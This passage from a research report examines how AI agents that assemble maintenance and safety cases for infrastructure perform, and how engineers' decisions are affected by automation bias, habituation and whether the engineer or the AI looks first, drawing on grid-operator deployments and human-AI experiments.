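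Epoch's tasks come from one research organisation, and none involves deciding whether a structure is safe. They show that standard benchmark scores can hide large differences in performance on professional work, but they don't show how well the same models would assess a corroded girder.

### A tool in grid control rooms

TenneT, which operates the Dutch transmission grid, uses GridOptions to help control-room staff deal with congestion, which occurs when more power is due to flow through a line than it can safely carry. Staff can relieve the line by changing switches at substations so that some of the power takes another route. This can be cheaper than paying power stations to change their output.

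Finding a good set of switching actions is hard because there are many combinations and each change affects flows elsewhere in the grid. GridOptions searches for several options that perform well in different ways, and screens them with fast calculations of the resulting flows. Grid staff make the final choice. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on such switching, reports that staff use the tool to deal with congestion that is forecast for the next day. This gives them time to examine the options. They would not have that time if a line had just failed.

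The only figure for the benefit of TenneT's tool is an estimate. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that, according to the tool's results, even simple switching plans could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. This estimate of the plans' potential does not show how often staff chose one, whether they would have found it without the tool, or how much congestion fell after TenneT introduced the tool.

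GridOptions also differs from the agents in the tests because it relies on optimisation and physical simulation, and does not read old reports or write an argument about them. Its deployment shows that a grid operator will put a tool offering several options into a control room, but gives little evidence of whether a language model can assemble a sound case from maintenance records.

### A grid-study agent in development

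RTE, the French transmission operator, is working on an agent that uses a language model. RTE's engineers regularly run studies to test whether the grid could cope with events such as the loss of a line. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026), Picault and Goubet of RTE describe software that lets an agent operate the company's simulator through 34 tools.

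In their design, a planning agent breaks the request into steps and an engineer approves the plan. Other agents then load a model of the grid, run the simulations and summarise the results, returning to the engineer for approval at each new stage of the study. The software can also write out the study as a program that someone else can rerun to check the result.

A simulation of a national grid can produce more results than a language model can take in at once, so the software first filters and condenses them, leaving out limits it does not classify as critical. The agent can request the full results, but it would need a reason to do so. A badly chosen filter could hide a problem, as the summary that labelled P-204's vibration normal did.

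Picault and Goubet's system is still a prototype. In preliminary tests, the agent completed a study of what would happen if parts of the grid failed, both on standard test grids and on grids the size of RTE's. They give no success rate. They plan to evaluate the tools in isolation, then whole studies carried out by agents, and finally the experience of early users at RTE.

### Finding evidence for safety cases

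The engineering company AtkinsRéalis has built a tool called Digital Safety Case. Its engineers often have to search long documents for evidence for each claim in a safety case. The tool uses language models to find passages and sets them beside the relevant claim and argument. It relies on an ontology, a structured description of what a safe design and its operation should include, which also helps it identify gaps.

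Powell interviewed two of the company's AI managers for BCS, the UK's chartered institute for IT. They say that the tool doesn't write content or make decisions, and that it reports when it cannot find evidence. The team first tried it on mock nuclear safety cases, then moved to defence cases on clients' systems. The team releases each new version to a small group of experienced users before a wider launch. The managers describe transport and energy as possible next areas for the tool, so the interview does not provide evidence of how it performs in railway or power grid maintenance.

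According to the company, safety engineers have reported saving about 20% of their time. IBM's cut from minutes to seconds with Condition Insight sounds far more impressive, but it covers only the collecting of evidence. If collecting evidence takes a quarter of an engineer's time, a tool that removes four-fifths of that work saves 20% overall:

0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20

The AtkinsRéalis managers do not explain how engineers estimated the saving. They mention testing the tool against completed safety cases, but do not report how often it found the right evidence or overlooked something important. How often the tool overlooks evidence matters more than the time saved to an engineer who relies on its report that no evidence exists.

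### Missed defects and needless repairs

None of these tests and deployments measured whether operators missed fewer defects or made fewer unnecessary repairs. IBM ran Condition Insight on about 1,500 real assets, which was close to the right setting for measuring this, but it did not track what happened to the assets afterward.

Test accuracy is a poor measure of performance because most assets are healthy most of the time. Suppose an operator has 1,000 pumps, 20 of which have a serious fault. Missing a fault costs £50,000, and opening a healthy pump costs £1,000. The table compares the operator's current practice with two imaginary agents and with a rule that never flags anything.

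| Method | Faults missed | Healthy pumps opened | Correct verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never flag a pump | 20 | 0 | 98.0% | £1,000,000 |
| Agent A | 10 | 20 | 97.0% | £520,000 |
| Current practice | 6 | 60 | 93.4% | £360,000 |
| Agent B | 2 | 90 | 90.8% | £190,000 |

The method with the most correct verdicts costs the most, and the one with the fewest costs the least. A supplier could truthfully advertise Agent A as more accurate than the operator's engineers, even though it would miss four more faults than they would. Agent B would save money, but crews would open 30 more healthy pumps and could damage something or fit a part badly each time.

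Measuring missed faults takes a large trial because faults are rare. Suppose an operator randomly assigns pumps to current practice or to an agent, and wants to detect a fall in the share of faults missed from 30% to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many faulty pumps:

n ≈ 7.84 × [0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

If 2% of pumps are faulty, each group needs about 14,500 pumps. At that rate, IBM's 1,500 assets would have contained only about 30 faults. An operator could use fewer pumps by applying both methods to the same ones, because differences between pumps would then matter less.

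The operator must also find the faults that both methods missed. If crews open only flagged pumps, an unsuspected fault stays hidden until the pump fails. The operator would have to open a random sample of the other pumps too, or use overhauls scheduled regardless of the readings. If the agent's case and the engineer's view were both on file before each overhaul, the operator could compare them with what the crew found inside.

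## Do people decide better when an AI hands them a case?

Even an accurate agent cannot guarantee good decisions, because an engineer can reject a sound case or approve a flawed one. In the experiment closest to infrastructure, people with AI advice acted faster in two of three emergencies but did not make significantly fewer errors. Nobody appears to have published a trial in which qualified engineers decided cases assembled by AI about real assets. Most of the other evidence comes from medicine, the military and online tasks.

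### Two kinds of error

Automation bias can lead people to follow wrong advice, which psychologists call a commission error. In the specimen bridge case, the engineer would have made this error by accepting the advice that trucks could keep crossing because the new plates made up for the lost steel.

People can also make omission errors, missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. An engineer who read a case that did not mention the crack in the Interstate 40 bridge, and looked no further, would have made this error. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, warns that nuclear safety reviewers may treat the lack of an AI warning as evidence that there is no problem, even when the system could not have detected one.

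Skitka, Mosier and Burdick demonstrated both errors in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect aid missed events that it failed to flag, and followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it. On the monitoring task, people without the aid did better.

Most later experiments focus on commission errors, perhaps because it is easy to plant a wrong recommendation and count who follows it. This leaves a serious gap for asset cases, because at Oroville and on Interstate 40 the reports people relied on lacked the decisive evidence.

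### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed results from 87. One group had a standard alarm display and paper procedures. A second group's display filtered out non-critical alarms. A third had the filter and on-screen procedures, and a fourth had both plus an AI adviser.

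The adviser detected faults early, described their likely consequences and listed the recovery steps, shortened to suit the state of the plant. It combined a probabilistic model, based on the plant's physics, with software that had learned good control settings by trial and error, and did not use a language model (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*).

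The table compares the group that had the adviser with the group that had everything else.

| Emergency | Speed with the AI | Consequences for the plant | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pressure control fails | Faster reaction and recovery | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | Faster reaction, response and recovery | Better | No significant difference |
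| Temperature control fails, with a flood of alarms | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI group also rated higher on overall performance in the first two emergencies, but the researchers based that rating on recovery time, so it repeats the result on speed. The better consequences after the nitrogen failure are stronger evidence that the advice improved the outcome for the plant. During the alarm flood, when people most needed help, the AI group acknowledged more alarms but did not do significantly better on any other measure.

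Amazu and colleagues report significance levels but no effect sizes, and with only 21 people in each of these groups, they could easily have missed a real benefit. By the sample-size formula for the pump trial, the AI would have had to cut the error rate from 50% to about 13% to give them an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A simpler tool, an alarm filter, did seem to reduce errors in the alarm flood. Participants who had the filter made fewer errors than those with the standard display, and a difference at least that large would arise about 3% of the time if the filter had no effect. But the researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, so one or two could have looked significant by chance.

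Abbas and colleagues appear to have analysed the same experiment, so their paper is not independent confirmation. They averaged results across the three emergencies and found that people with and without the AI did about equally well at recovering the plant and avoiding serious consequences. The AI group scored lower on situational awareness, which is how well people understand what the plant is doing and will do next. The paper's abstract, however, reports that awareness increased.

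Eye-tracking showed that during critical alarms, people with the adviser looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures, which suggests why awareness might have fallen. Relying on the suggestions is efficient when they are right, and the researchers treated the AI's control settings as ideal. The experiment can therefore show what good advice achieves, but not whether participants would have caught bad advice.

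The trial closest to nuclear operations also used students. According to Abbas and colleagues, 32 graduate students with backgrounds similar to those of new operators used a tool that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. The tool cut their errors and decision time by 25% each.

Tests with working operators are less common than new designs. Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta (2025), in *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms*, found 81 relevant studies and examined 25 recent ones closely. Only 11 of the 25 used a user-centred approach to assess the system. Four of the 25 came from researchers involved in the formaldehyde experiment, so the field has less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests.

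A control-room operator may have minutes to respond, while an engineer deciding about a corroded girder can often take days and send someone to measure it. The engineer has a better chance of catching a mistake, but also has to judge an argument built from old records. None of these experiments tested that task.

### Experts who receive wrong advice

Pathologists are a useful comparison because they too make expert judgments from imperfect evidence. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology staff, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then repeated the task after a two-week break with an AI's estimate on the screen.

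With the AI, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. But the estimate is also used to decide whether a sample is suitable for one method of DNA sequencing, which needs at least 25% tumour cells. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (7%), someone moved from the correct side of that threshold to the wrong side, in line with a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate moved someone from the wrong side to the correct one.

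With the AI, the experts' average error fell, but they changed slightly more threshold judgments from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of these changes may just be experts disagreeing with their own judgments from two weeks earlier, and practice may explain part of the fall in average error.

The 7% is also too low a measure of how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 estimates include all those where the AI was right and nobody could have made this mistake.

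Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the AI's number pulled people towards it, an effect called anchoring. They modelled the final answer roughly as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − w) × own first estimate + w × AI's estimate

The weight on the AI's estimate, w, was about 0.44. It was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it. Suppose an engineer would have judged that a bridge can carry 2 tons, but sees an agent's figure of 6 tons first. With w = 0.44, the engineer settles on:

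0.56 × 2 + 0.44 × 6 ≈ 3.8 tons

Under the federal rule, a bridge that can carry less than 3 tons must be closed. This one would stay open, although the engineer would have closed it if working without the agent. The engineer would not have accepted the agent's figure, and might sincerely report having corrected it.

More experienced staff shifted their judgments less towards the AI's. People who felt more confident while using the AI shifted theirs more, so managers should not take an engineer's confidence in a decision as a sign of careful checking.

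Training may offer some protection. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, saw advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

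In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested. An operator could likewise show engineers how often an agent has been right on similar assets.

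The comparison does not prove that military training made the difference, because the researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. Cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public, although the adjusted estimates account for this.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues interpret as distrust of algorithms. But judging by the number of trials, this figure includes people who had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice, so it probably overstates distrust considerably.

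Some experiments find little or no automation bias. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed 37 user studies and found contradictory results, even among experts who had a similar type of AI help. They attribute many of the contradictions to vague task descriptions, artificial settings and too little testing with intended users. Researchers have not settled whether experts resist bad advice better on their own work than students do in a laboratory, although it is reasonable to expect that they do. An operator would be unwise to assume that expertise is enough to keep people from following bad advice.

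### Is the pair better than either one alone?

An operator cares whether AI advice sometimes misleads people, and also whether an engineer with an AI outperforms both the engineer alone and the AI alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, pooled 106 experiments. People with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, which would put the average aided person ahead of about 74% of unaided people. But the pairs did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

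Human-AI pairs tended to gain when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better or the task involved making decisions. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few used models like today's.

Simple arithmetic shows why the engineer's contribution gets harder as the AI improves. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right. The engineer catches a share c of its errors, and wrongly overrules a share s of its correct proposals. The pair makes fewer mistakes than the AI alone only if:

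(1 − p) × c > p × s

If the AI is right 90% of the time, an engineer improves on its accuracy only if the share of its errors they catch is more than nine times the share of its correct proposals they overrule. Suppose the engineer catches 30% of the errors and overrules 10% of the correct proposals. Out of 100 cases, the engineer repairs 3 and spoils 9, so the pair gets 84 right, where the AI alone would have got 90. If the engineer alone would have got 80 right, the pair still does better than the engineer alone. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the share of errors caught would have to be more than 99 times the share of correct proposals overruled.

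Counting mistakes equally is misleading for safety decisions, though. In the earlier pump example, a missed fault cost £50,000 and a needless inspection £1,000. Suppose that all the AI's errors are missed faults and all the engineer's wrong overrules lead to needless inspections. The condition for saving money at 90% accuracy is then:

0.1 × c × 50,000 > 0.9 × s × 1,000

The engineer now needs a c of only 0.18 times s. An engineer who lowers overall accuracy can still be well worth having if their overrules are mostly cautious. An engineer who wrongly dismisses the AI's warnings would have the opposite effect.

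Two later trials by Goh and colleagues used GPT-4, a stronger model than those in most of the earlier experiments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with conventional resources had 74%, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points above the doctors with conventional resources, so the doctors who used it missed most of what it could have contributed.

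In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 doctors decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. They also spent longer on each case. Stronger models can therefore raise people's performance, but neither trial found that people using a model clearly beat the model alone.

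Both trials gave the model and the doctors the same written facts, so they did not test the value of knowledge that no record contains. An engineer may have such knowledge, for example that a crew greases bearings without logging it. This kind of local knowledge led practitioners to override IBM's tool, and it is the best reason to expect an engineer to add something to a good agent.

### What it costs to check

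A case with links should help an engineer catch errors, but explanations in general have a disappointing record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation to the AI's advice did not significantly help human-AI pairs.

In *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only when it lets a person verify the AI's answer. A list of the factors that most influenced a prediction may be accurate, but it seldom shows whether the prediction is right. By contrast, anyone can check a highlighted route through a maze by following it to see whether it reaches the exit.

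*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) describes five experiments on how effort affects checking. In them, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check. They had little effect when the maze was easy, because solving it unaided took little effort. People also relied less on wrong answers when they stood to earn more for correct ones.

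This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it. Checking a claim is worthwhile when:

cost of checking < chance the claim is wrong × cost of acting on the error

Suppose an engineer's time costs £60 an hour, a claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the error would cost £1,000. The expected loss from accepting the claim unchecked is £10. If a link opens the exact vibration reading, checking takes a minute and costs £1, so it is worth doing. But no single record can prove a claim that nobody has repaired the pump since March, so the engineer would have to repeat the agent's search. If that takes 25 minutes, it costs £25, and an engineer using the same rule would accept the claim without checking.

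Evidence links therefore make commission errors much easier to catch than omission errors. A log of the agent's searches narrows the difference by making some omissions quick to spot.

The rule also treats the operator and the engineer as one person. The engineer spends time on checks today, while the operator or the public bears most of the losses if something fails years later. An engineer with a full queue may skip checks that the operator would pay for.

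Even quick checks add up. The ten-claim case on P-204 has 12 citations, so opening them all would take the engineer 12 minutes at a minute each. That is 40% to 60% of the time IBM's practitioners said they spend collecting the evidence by hand.

There seems to be no published count of how many links engineers open in AI-built maintenance cases. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked a link inside a Google AI summary on 1% of visits to pages with such a summary. Engineers should check far more often, since people looking up everyday facts have little reason to. An operator can measure this by logging which records engineers open before they decide.

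The effort it takes to disagree with an AI also affects people's decisions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a randomised experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Participants sceptical of AI found more of the errors than those enthusiastic about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the experiment as evidence of automation bias.

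Many maintenance tools could easily recreate this problem. If engineers can accept a case with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, they have an incentive to accept. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive.

Adding counter-evidence to the case does not always help either. Ziadeh and Knoche report that in some studies, people who saw evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and spent more time considering it. In others, the evidence only added to people's mental workload. They also found that overloaded users may follow the AI or stop using it. An operator would do better to show the one or two records most likely to change the decision than every record that disagrees with the recommendation.

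### Effects that appear after months of use

Most experiments last one session, but an engineer might use the same agent every working day for years. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

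They separate the effect of a tool into parts. The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses it. The habituation effect is the further change that comes from having used it on all the earlier decisions. Together they give the total effect:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

Suppose engineers find 70 of every 100 serious faults without an agent. On their first day with one they find 82, because they read each case closely and open the records. Two years later they find 68, because the agent has nearly always been right and they have stopped checking. The immediate effect is +12, the habituation effect is −14 and the total is −2. A one-session trial would have measured only the gain of 12.

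Habituation can also help. Engineers might find only 72 faults at first and 85 after a year, once they learn that the agent is good with work orders and poor with photographs. A short trial would then make the agent look almost useless. Wang and Baiocchi's paper contains theory and simulations but no new data on people, so it does not show which pattern is more common.

Vigilance may fall as agents improve. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Laboratory participants also have a different task from engineers, because they see a wrong answer every few minutes. In the aircraft experiment, about half of the advice was wrong. An engineer who reviews five cases a day, 250 days a year, with an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, would have to stay alert for about one bad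 case a month.

An algorithm's early mistakes can also make people sceptical, so that they later rely on it too little, according to studies that Wang and Baiocchi cite. If an operator introduces an unfinished agent, its engineers could lose trust in the agent before it becomes reliable.

Measuring these effects requires a different trial from a common design in which researchers decide at random, case by case, whether a person gets the AI's help. An engineer who used the agent on yesterday's pump may examine today's differently even without it, so the unaided cases no longer show how an engineer works without AI. Wang and Baiocchi show that this can bias the result when people grow complacent, tire of alerts or learn when to trust the tool.

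Their alternative randomises people instead of cases. Some engineers would use the agent throughout, some would never use it, and the rest would start or stop on different dates. Comparing new users with long-standing ones in the same month measures the effect of habituation. Comparing people who have just stopped with people who never started shows whether using the agent has changed how well they work without it.

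## Who should look first, the engineer or the AI?

An operator that adopts an AI agent also has to choose between AI-first review, where the engineer reads the agent's case before forming a view, and engineer-first review, where the engineer records a view before seeing the case. IBM's Condition Insight Agent is AI-first, because a worker who selects an asset gets the AI's conclusion straight away.

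In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers can find fewer safety problems when an AI looks first than when they work alone. The paper is about hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways a system could harm someone, but the reasoning also applies to an asset case. An engineer who starts from an AI's list thinks mainly about what is on it, and so tends to miss problems the AI didn't know about.

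### How an AI's list could narrow an engineer's thinking

Siddique describes four mechanisms and gives each a number for how much of the engineer's ability survives it.

Scope framing occurs when the AI's way of dividing up a problem makes other kinds of hazard harder to think of. Siddique's example is a robot that cares for older people at home. An AI trained on general robotics might list collisions and mechanical failures, and an engineer working from that list might never ask how a resident with dementia would react to the robot. Siddique assumes that 80% of the possible hazards stay in view.

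The AI's list also changes how engineers spend their effort. Checking the list is a bounded task with visible progress, while looking for what it lacks is open-ended. Siddique assumes that engineers spend 70% of their effort checking the list and 30% looking for what it lacks.

An engineer who finds a hazard may doubt it because the AI did not list it. Siddique assumes that engineers keep 70% of such findings. Managers who see an AI draft an analysis in minutes may also shorten the schedule, for example from 40 hours to 24.

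Siddique multiplies the four numbers to get s, the share of the engineer's ability that survives:

s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10

The engineer keeps only about a tenth of their ability to find what the AI missed.

Let qAI be the share of safety problems that the AI finds, qh the share that an engineer would find alone, and Q the share in the final analysis. Siddique assumes that the engineer keeps everything the AI found. The AI misses a share 1 − qAI. The engineer would normally find qh of those problems but now finds only s × qh, so:

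Q = qAI + (1 − qAI) × s × qh

Siddique sets the AI's detection rate, qAI, at 0.65 and the engineer's, qh, at 0.85. Out of 100 problems, the AI finds 65 and misses 35. An engineer at full ability would find about 30 of those 35, for a total of 95. With s at 0.10, the engineer keeps only a tenth of that ability and finds about 3, for a total of 68. The same engineer working alone would have found 85.

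Siddique compares this with three other orders of work.

| Order of work | What happens | Problems found, according to Siddique |
|---|---|---|
| AI first | The AI writes an analysis and the engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent, then merged | Engineers and the AI work without seeing each other's results, and a lead analyst combines them | 88% |
| AI for clerical tasks only | Engineers do all the safety reasoning, and the AI handles formatting and cross-references to standards | 84% |
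| Engineer first | The engineer writes an analysis and asks the AI to find gaps in it | 90% |

The engineer-first figure comes from a second formula. Here a is the share of the AI's valid additions that the engineer accepts, and r is the extent to which seeing the engineer's analysis limits the AI's own search:

Q = qh + (1 − qh) × a × (1 − r) × qAI

With a at 0.7 and r at 0.3, this gives 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90.

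### Checking the model

Siddique chose all these values as plausible illustrations rather than measuring them, and calls for experiments to do so. The published results also contain some errors and uneven comparisons.

One error concerns how good the AI must be before AI-first review does no harm. Setting Q equal to qh in the AI-first formula gives:

qAI = qh × (1 − s) / (1 − s × qh) ≈ 0.84

Siddique derives the same expression but reports a threshold of 0.74. An AI that found 74% of the problems would bring the AI-first total to 76%, below the engineer's 85%. An operator that relied on the published threshold would switch to AI-first review too early.

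The 88% for independent work assumes three engineers, while the 68% for AI-first review assumes one. With three, AI-first review reaches 73%. With one engineer, Siddique's formula for independent work gives 84%, which is impossible because the engineer alone finds 85% and the merged list includes everything the engineer found. The error arises because the formula's adjustment for shared blind spots raises each engineer's miss rate above the model's initial 15%. If the engineer's misses and the AI's are unrelated, merging their lists gives 1 − 0.15 × 0.35, or about 95%. The AI also adds almost nothing to the published 88%, since the formula gives 88% for three engineers without it.

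Whether engineer-first review is better than AI-first review depends heavily on time. Siddique writes that schedule cuts also affect the engineer's initial analysis in engineer-first review, but leaves this effect out of the formula. With no cuts, engineer-first review finds 90% of the problems and AI-first review finds 70%. With the same 40% cut for both, qh falls from 0.85 to 0.51 and engineer-first review finds about 67%, roughly the same as AI-first review. In this model, engineer-first review is better only if managers leave enough time for it.

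The model also ignores false alarms. An AI that listed every conceivable fault would get a perfect score, although no engineer could use its list. Because the model treats everything on the AI's list as correct, the 70% of effort spent on checking achieves nothing in the model. It therefore leaves out one of the main benefits of an engineer's review, which in the specimen bridge case exposed the unsupported claim about the strengthening plates.

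The ranking changes as the AI improves, even with Siddique's other values held fixed. An engineer alone finds 85% in every row below.

| Problems the AI finds alone | AI-first review | Engineer-first review |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 68% | 90% |
| 75% | 77% | 91% |
| 85% | 86% | 91% |
| 95% | 95% | 92% |
| 99% | 99% | 92% |

AI-first review overtakes engineer-first review when the AI finds about 91% of the problems. Engineer-first review barely improves because the engineer still rejects 30% of the AI's valid additions, while the AI-first formula assumes the engineer accepts everything the AI found. If engineers accepted every valid addition and the AI worked independently, engineer-first review would never be worse than AI-first review, given the same time. The result therefore depends on how well people find what an AI has missed and how willing they are to change their minds, both of which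 experiments can measure.

### Does recording a judgment first help?

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways to make people think before accepting advice. The 199 participants saw pictures of meals and were asked to replace whichever ingredient had the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised and suggested a replacement. In a quarter of the meals, its list left out the highest-carbohydrate ingredient, so it suggested replacing the wrong one.

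On those meals, people without the AI picked the right ingredient 49% of the time. People who saw the AI's suggestion and explanation straight away did so 8% of the time. The researchers tested three other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, in which people had to either answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. With these designs, people were right 27% of the time.

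These results give a rough estimate of s. People kept 16% (8/49) of their ability with the ordinary design and 55% (27/49) with the forcing designs. Siddique's AI-first formula then gives totals of 70% and 81%, both below the engineer's 85%. But the participants were members of the public, and they saw a wrong suggestion as well as an incomplete list.

Answering first did not work significantly better than waiting or clicking. Accuracy across all the meals was about the same with the forcing designs (57%) as without them (56%). With these designs, people caught more bad advice but must have made less use of good advice.

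Professionals were much less affected. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and eight recorded their own first. For the findings with the most reliable answer key, the AI-first radiologists caught 73% of what the AI had missed, and the others caught 75%.

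If the 75% represents unaided ability, s is about 0.97. The AI-first formula then gives a total of 94%, well above the engineer alone, which reverses Siddique's conclusion. However, the groups were small, and the form asked about all 33 findings one by one, so the AI could not narrow the list of things to consider. An engineer reading an open-ended case has no such list. A fixed checklist of faults might offer the same protection, but the experiment did not test that.

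Seeing the AI's output first made the radiologists more likely to accept its false alarms. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its output first reported nonexistent findings 41% of the time, compared with 36% for those who made their own judgment first.

The radiologists who judged first changed only 5% of the answers on which they disagreed with the AI, although it was more accurate overall than they were. They were right to keep some of those answers. But in Siddique's model, if engineers accepted only 5% of an AI's valid additions, engineer-first review would find 85.3% of the problems, hardly better than having no AI.

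*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which doctors were more willing to change their minds. The trial compared two ways of using a customised GPT-4 on written cases. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. The 43 who answered first scored 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant. In the second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors consulted the AI and fell in 12.

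On those final decisions, the AI-first doctors did 8.9 percentage points better than the others. This is consistent with Siddique's model, because the AI here was better than the doctors, scoring 87% on its own in the main results. With those abilities and Siddique's other values, the formulas predict 88% for AI-first and 86% for judging first. The comparison is rough, since the scores are marks for clinical reasoning rather than shares of problems found.

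In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five doctors diagnosed 82 difficult cases and then reconsidered them with an AI's answer, while six others saw the AI's answer from the start. Accuracy was similar, but the doctors who judged first ended up agreeing with the AI more closely, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 compared with 0.29 to 0.75, which is the opposite of what anchoring would predict. The groups were not well matched, because three of the six who saw the AI's answer from the start were less experienced, but recording a view first still does not guarantee that someone will defend it.

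### The effect of time pressure

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports the experiment most like reviewing a case. In it, 393 members of the public were asked to act as city councillors. A company had polluted the water supply and was offering to deal with the pollution if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants read seven documents, including a map, a leaked cost estimate and a campaign pamphlet, and wrote an essay defending a decision. They earned points for valid arguments, references and judgments about which sources to trust.

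Some people could use a chatbot from the start, some only in the last third of the time, and some not at all. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start did better. People who had it only for the first third averaged 3.8 points, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays, and they gained far more from the extra time than those who started with the chatbot. People who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it.

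Siddique expects time pressure to make AI-first review worse, but in this experiment the AI helped most when time was short. An engineer with ten minutes to decide whether to close a bridge may do better to start with the agent's case, while one with an afternoon has more reason to read the records first.

### What a first judgment costs

Judging first added little time in the two studies of professionals that measured it. The radiologists averaged 191 seconds per X-ray when they judged first and 189 when they did not. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judging first took 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the researchers had already given both groups the facts. An engineer who had to collect the records by hand before judging would lose most of the time the agent saves.

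The engineer could instead start with the records the agent collected, without seeing its conclusions. That protects against a wrong conclusion but not against a missing record, because the agent still decides what the engineer sees. Before opening the file, the engineer could therefore write down what it should contain. For pump P-204, the list might include an alignment measurement from August and any handheld vibration readings. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it takes only a minute or two and gives the engineer a list to check the file against.

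Lower acceptance is a bigger drawback of judging first than lost time. The radiologists who judged first called the AI useful for 17% of the images, compared with 36% in the other group, and some complained that it did not fit smoothly into their work. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to stop them following bad advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions* (2026) traces such methods to medicine and aviation and warns that too much disruption can raise mental workload and reduce performance. By contrast, at least 95% of the doctors in both groups of the trial by Everett and colleagues enjoyed using the tool, but people who volunteer for an AI study may like AI more than most.

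Recording an engineer's first judgment also helps measure reliance on the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that agreement with an AI does not reveal whether a person relied on it or had already reached the same answer. With the first answer on file, an operator can calculate how often engineers switch to the AI's answer and, once crews have inspected the asset, how often they were right to switch.

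### Keeping the AI's view independent

Letting the engineer look first can also influence the AI. In the doctors' trial, the AI was supposed to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers, but it received both together. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen the doctor's answers. An engineer could easily mistake such copying for a second opinion.

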